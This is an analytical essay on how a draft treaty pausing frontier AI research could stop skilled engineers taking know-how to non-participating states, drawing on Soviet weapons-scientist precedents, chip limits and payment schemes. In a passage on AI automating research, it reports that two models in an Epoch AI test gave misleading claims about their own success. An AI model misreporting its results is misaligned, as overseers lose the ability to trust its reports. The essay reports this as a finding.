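In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each participating state must prevent prohibited AI research by anyone within its jurisdiction. Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run across sites that inspectors might miss, and better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications stay legal. A technical body created by the treaty would decide which restricted work may continue under monitoring and which must stop.

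Article VIII also bars participating states from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. Scher and colleagues worded this broadly because a project can span several countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Even if only the engineer's country has joined, it must stop the engineer.

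Under Article IX, which deals with detection, each state assigns an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and to punish those who break the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work now, and place auditors in former AI companies.

Neither article requires a state to keep its engineers in the country. If an engineer resigned and flew to a non-participating state, employment monitoring might reveal it within weeks, but she could have started her new job by then. Scher and colleagues mostly leave the choice of tools to each government. For the United States, they mention deemed-export rules, which currently don't cover most training methods. They also point to paid work as an incentive, citing the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began giving former Soviet weapons scientists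 civilian projects in 1994.

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, and several could help catch people who plan to leave. Intelligence agencies could search financial records for signs of hiring, and police could pose as foreign recruiters. Governments could also reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

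Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, assuming that most people and investors obey the law and that enforcement is credible. A non-participating state might not enforce the ban at all, so the guess is of little use for predicting how engineers who moved there would behave.

### Five ways around the controls

An engineer can help a foreign laboratory without leaving home, and some are already abroad. The table compares the existing instruments across five routes by which know-how could reach a non-participating state.

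| Instrument | Moving abroad | Working remotely | Teaching others | Already living abroad | Holding a non-participating state's citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American export rules, including deemed exports | Do not stop the move | Cover controlled technology, but probably few training methods | Same limit, and published work is free to share | Still apply to American technology, but violations are hard to discover | Can limit what the person learns before a pause |
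| Security clearance | Travel duties end with access | Protects only classified information | Protects only classified information | Secrecy lasts for life, but is hard to enforce | Usually not available |
| Noncompete or garden leave | Delays some people by months, or up to two years | Stronger, because a local judge can act | Adds little to trade-secret law | Rarely enforceable | Loses most of its force if the person goes home |
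| Ban on foreign employment | Makes the job a crime, but police may have to wait for a visit home | Strong, if the law covers remote work | Works only if the law mentions teaching | Covers citizens on paper | May lapse once the person leaves |
| Exit approval or exit ban | Strong while it lasts | No effect | No effect online | No effect | Hard to justify, and the person's own government may object |

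Exit bans work best against engineers who try to move abroad, but they don't stop engineers from working remotely for foreign employers. A ban on foreign employment is better suited to stopping remote work, because the engineer, the bank account and the computer are all within reach of local police.

Teaching is harder to police. One engineer could explain a method to dozens of people in an afternoon, and prosecutors would have to find out what was said. The treaty's ban on teaching binds states, so each would need a domestic law to apply it to individuals. In the United States, that law would raise the free-speech question that *The Progressive* left open.

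Engineers who already live in a non-participating state can work there without crossing a border. Some will have worked at leading laboratories, because people in this field change jobs often. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. It argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop general expertise from spreading when people change jobs.

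Participating states could put pressure on a government that hosts these engineers. Article XII of the draft lists trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps to try before sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues also suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could become a crime against humanity. That might allow courts to try an engineer of any nationality, although someone would still have to arrest the engineer.

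Citizens of non-participating states who work in California or London can usually go home whatever their contracts say. A participating state could give them a reason to stay by offering permanent residence to idled engineers. This would cost little, and engineers who lost their jobs would not risk losing the right to remain as well. The US Congress made a similar offer in 1992, when it made up to 750 visas available to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

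### Redrawing the list of countries

Governments aimed the current rules at their rivals, some of whom would be partners in a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with weaker but still significant AI capabilities stay out. In that case, many of the current restrictions would apply to the wrong destinations.

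| Rule | Present destinations | Problem if China and NATO members joined |
|---|---|---|
| American rule on work at advanced chip plants | Plants whose owners are based in China or another arms-embargoed country | Blocks work in a partner state, but not in most states outside the pause |
| American permanent ban for former intelligence staff | China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria | Treats China like states that may have stayed out |
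| Taiwan's travel approvals | Mainland China | Cover trips to a partner but not to Dubai or Singapore |
| Australia's foreign work authorisations | Every country except Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States | Exempt New Zealand even if it stays out |

The United States would need a separate list for frontier training, because it would still want China on its existing lists to keep Americans from helping the Chinese military. Australia would only have to change its list of exempt countries.

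The list would also have to change when a country left. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly so that the remaining signatories could react quickly if an outsider began to catch up. Under either proposal, the departing state would keep its engineers, including any foreigners who had settled there. One withdrawal could therefore put more know-how outside the agreement than years of engineers emigrating individually.

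If China joined the pause and kept its promises, engineers who moved there would not take know-how outside it. This matters because, for many Chinese-educated researchers now working in the United States, the obvious foreign job offer would come from Beijing or Hangzhou. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China.

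If China were secretly cheating on a joint pause, the same move would be among the most dangerous. American officials might therefore want to restrict travel to China even during the pause, and Chinese officials might want to restrict travel to California for the same reason. Interviews and embedded auditors could reduce each side's suspicion that the other is cheating.

### What Soviet weapons scientists did

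The collapse of the Soviet Union provides the best evidence of what specialists with dangerous skills do when their work ends. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), between 10,000 and 20,000 people formed the core of Russia's research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge that might interest a rogue state. Government funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994.

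Few Russian scientists emigrated in the early 1990s. From 1990 through 1993, slightly over 2,000 workers a year left Russia's science sector for all other countries combined, equal to roughly 0.2 percent of the nearly one million scientists and engineers that Russian institutes employed in 1991. The official figures are incomplete and do not separate out weapons specialists. Many more people left science but stayed in Russia, and several institute directors told the National Research Council that they had lost many of their best staff to business.

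Some engineers did try to work for a hostile state. CNS's *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, compiled by a nonproliferation research centre in California, describes how Anatoliy Rubtsov posed as a Russian official and recruited missile specialists in Miass to work for North Korea, offering $1,500 to $4,000 a month. Ten of the recruits visited North Korea in August 1992 to check that the jobs were real. Russian police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport in October and a second group in November, bringing the total to 64. The first group spent two months at a rest house near Moscow before going home.

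Russia also threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear experts. This is a useful precedent for pressuring the hiring state, but weaker evidence that the know-how stayed in Russia. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the South African news site IOL, reports partly circumstantial evidence that designs from the same Miass bureau eventually reached North Korea.

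It was easier for police in Moscow to stop the missile engineers than it would be to stop AI engineers during a training pause. The missile engineers had one recruiter and travelled in large groups to a country with few flights. AI engineers could leave separately on ordinary tourist trips and meet their new employer in a third country.

A decade later, researchers surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 21 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The share was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among the others. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing than their colleagues.

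The survey probably overstates how many scientists would have gone, since considering a move takes no effort. It also left out institutes run by the atomic energy ministry, which refused access. The lower figure for grant recipients, 12 percent against 25 percent, suggests that grants helped, but scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West. Ball and Gerber, who ran the survey, judged in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that the assistance programmes were successful overall, but warned that a fifth of survey participants remained open to such work.

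### How many would get through?

Suppose that 10 percent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies would move to a non-participating state if nothing stopped them, and that controls stop 95 percent of those who try. Of the 500 engineers willing to move, 25 would get through. If the same percentages applied to the estimated 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, 7,000 would be willing to move and 350 would get through.

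The Russian figures suggest a wide range. The low end is about 1 percent, slightly more than the share of the science workforce that emigrated in four years. The high end is the 21 percent who said they would consider a move. Neither percentage is a forecast. The table shows how many people would get through at three levels of control.

| Group | Share who would go | Controls stop 50% | Controls stop 80% | Controls stop 95% |
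|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 company staff | 1% | 25 | 10 | about 3 |
| 5,000 company staff | 10% | 250 | 100 | 25 |
| 5,000 company staff | 21% | 525 | 210 | about 53 |
| 70,000 conference-level experts | 1% | 350 | 140 | 35 |
| 70,000 conference-level experts | 10% | 3,500 | 1,400 | 350 |
| 70,000 conference-level experts | 21% | 7,350 | 2,940 | 735 |

If 100 engineers try to leave a state and it stops 95 percent of them, five get out. The same number get out if only ten try to leave and the state stops half. This is a reason to find out why engineers would leave before building a large system to hold them.

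Stopping 95 percent is very ambitious. Noncompetes as effective as Michigan's would hold back only about 80 of the 500 willing engineers. China's reported approval system might come close to 95 percent for people on its list, but no democracy has anything comparable. The 25 engineers who would still get through are only 0.5 percent of the original 5,000, below even the low end of Scher's guess for the research effort that would remain under a ban.

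The calculation also assumes that each person tries to leave only once. Suppose instead that all 500 try once a year until they succeed, and that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. About 113 would have left after five years and 200 after ten. In practice, some would give up, and police would keep a closer watch on those they had caught. But Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades, and even a good control would let some people out in that time.

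These totals don't include people who already live in non-participating states. If they made up 2 percent of the 70,000, there would be 1,400 of them, four times the 350 who got past the controls.

It is unclear whether 25 engineers could build a frontier model. The papers on DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 list 199 and 168 contributors. Twenty-five people are about an eighth of the DeepSeek list, while 350 are nearly as many as both lists combined. But a smaller team might have been able to do the work. Both lists may include people who made small contributions, and both companies wanted to finish quickly and build a product that many customers could use. A later team could also start from the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published.

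A new team might need more people than DeepSeek or Moonshot, which had working computing clusters and experience with earlier models. A team of 350 conference attendees would also be much weaker than one of 168 people from a single successful laboratory, since many attendees have never worked on a large training run.

A recruiter would try to hire the people who matter most. If 25 engineers included several who had planned whole training runs, those few could direct local programmers and teach them what they didn't know. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting, describes how a small group of talented researchers set the early pace in that field. One of them, the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, returned to Sweden from the United States in 1947, and in 1954 Sweden became the first country to make regular forecasts by computer.

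### Engineers still need chips

Skilled engineers cannot train a frontier model without a large number of chips. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during a well-run training job, or about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. The time a run would take is its total number of operations divided by that speed and by the number of chips.

| Size of run, in operations | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 30,000 H100s |
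|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup>, a small research experiment | 2 days | 42 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft treaty's cap | 5 years | 29 days | 1 day |
| 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 20 years | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights | 495 years | 8 years | 3 months |

Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A team with that many chips could run small experiments one after another but could not train a large model in any useful time. In a state with few chips, chip controls would therefore do more than travel bans to prevent the training of large models.

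A non-participating state might already own thousands of chips, or buy them before the pause began. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a much larger one, using a gigawatt of power, allows 12 months. A year of garden leave might therefore end just as the larger data centre opened. Keeping experienced engineers out would matter most in such a state, because they could be what its project lacked.

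Small experiments are much harder to control. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable. Such a cluster is still enough to develop many new methods, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fit under the treaty's cap in a little over four years.

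That rate came from the work of a whole industry. If a pause reduced research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the same improvement would take 42 years. The slowdown is unlikely to be strictly proportional, because researchers probably find the easiest improvements first and get in each other's way when many are working. An engineer who brought unpublished methods from a leading laboratory could save a new employer several of those years.

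A secret research team would eventually have to test its ideas on a larger scale. Scher notes that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Inspectors who reviewed the code on every large monitored cluster could stop the team from using its discoveries there, but not on a cluster in a state that refused inspections.

### When AI systems do the research

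AI systems already do some of the work that a foreign laboratory would hire an idled engineer to do. OpenAI found that agents could complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, a job that used to depend on experienced staff, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

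Anthropic's research has sped up as well. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

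A more demanding test produced different results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. The better result achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, after adjusting for speed, and both models' outputs included misleading claims about their success. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its technique. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but is improving exceptionally fast.

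These findings fit together if AI makes experts much more productive but cannot yet replace them. In that case, an engineer who gets through the controls is more dangerous than before. Suppose AI systems do 80 percent of a project's work and humans do the rest. Twenty-five engineers could then do what once took 125. At 95 percent, they could do the work of 500, more people than are on the DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lists combined. This assumes the team has a strong enough model and the engineers can keep up with checking its work.

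Controls on engineers, such as travel bans, would achieve little once AI can do all of the research. At that point, Scher writes, "only compute is needed", so a non-participating state would need just chips and a copy of a capable model. Participating states would have to guard model weights instead, which is possible for a model on a company's servers but not for one that anybody can download.

Automated research may reduce the importance of human engineers before a pause begins. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a legislature spent three years debating exit controls for engineers, the controls might serve little purpose by the time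 it finished.

Scher proposes several measures aimed at the AI systems themselves. A treaty could restrict chips to running approved models, require checks on what users ask those models to do, or limit computer code to 5 percent of the training data for new models. Most of these measures need inspectors with access to the chips, so they would be as hard to apply in a non-participating state as a research ban.

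### Paying people to stay

If a few dozen engineers would get through anyway, a government could spend money on reducing the number who want to leave. The ISTC took this approach. The Moscow Times (2011) reports that foreign donors, including the US government, put $1 billion into the programme and that tens of thousands of weapons experts took part. The National Research Council judged in 1996 that it had improved international security by offering meaningful civilian work. Russia nevertheless decided to leave the programme in 2011.

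If payments had the effect that the Russian survey suggests, they would roughly halve the number of people willing to go, from 500 to 240 in the example of 5,000 company staff. Without any controls, those 240 would still leave, compared with 25 under very strong controls and no payments. With both, about 12 would leave. Payments alone would work slightly better than controls that stopped half of the willing engineers, and they would not force anyone to stay.

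AI engineers would be much more expensive to keep than Soviet scientists. If at least 20,000 people took part in the ISTC, its whole budget over 17 years came to at most $50,000 per person. An AI engineer's salary of $500,000 for one year would be ten times that. A rich state could also offer several times that salary to the few engineers it wanted most, whereas North Korea's recruiter offered at most $4,000 a month.

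Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and have jobs. The few who care most about building the strongest possible model would be the hardest to persuade and perhaps the most useful to a foreign laboratory.

Paying engineers would also help the government keep track of where they work. Grant recipients have to report regularly on their work, and a missed report is an early sign that someone may have taken another job. For this reason, Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. Grant reporting is a milder form of monitoring than surveillance because engineers can refuse the grant.

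### Lists of people and the risk of repression

Stopping named engineers at the border requires a list of them, which a government could use against its critics. Scher acknowledges that verification measures could aid political repression or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse because, if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

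That reply may justify a pause without justifying every method of enforcing it. Supporters of exit bans would have to show that the bans prevent enough more departures than milder measures would to be worth the harm. In a democracy, they would also have to satisfy courts, which have usually demanded evidence about the individual.

Exit bans could make cheating harder to detect. Article X of the draft forbids states from restricting whistleblowers' movement as punishment and requires states to offer them asylum and safe travel documents. But under an exit ban, an engineer in Hangzhou who knew about a secret training run might need permission to leave from the same government that was hiding it, and her request could arouse suspicion.

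Some specialists might accept limits on where they can work. Most scientists in the Russian survey viewed controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad favourably. But weapons researchers know from the start that their work is secret and military, whereas AI engineers joined private companies to build commercial products, and many published their results and changed employers freely.

A compromise would let listed engineers travel freely among the participating states and stop them only from leaving for non-participating ones. A Chinese whistleblower could then fly to Paris, but French border officers would have to stop her from boarding a flight to a non-participating state. China would therefore have to share its list with France and every other participating state. Governments have already misused Interpol notices to pursue dissidents abroad, and a shared list of AI engineers would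 give them another way to do so. Each participating state would need the right to reject names it thought another government had added for political reasons.
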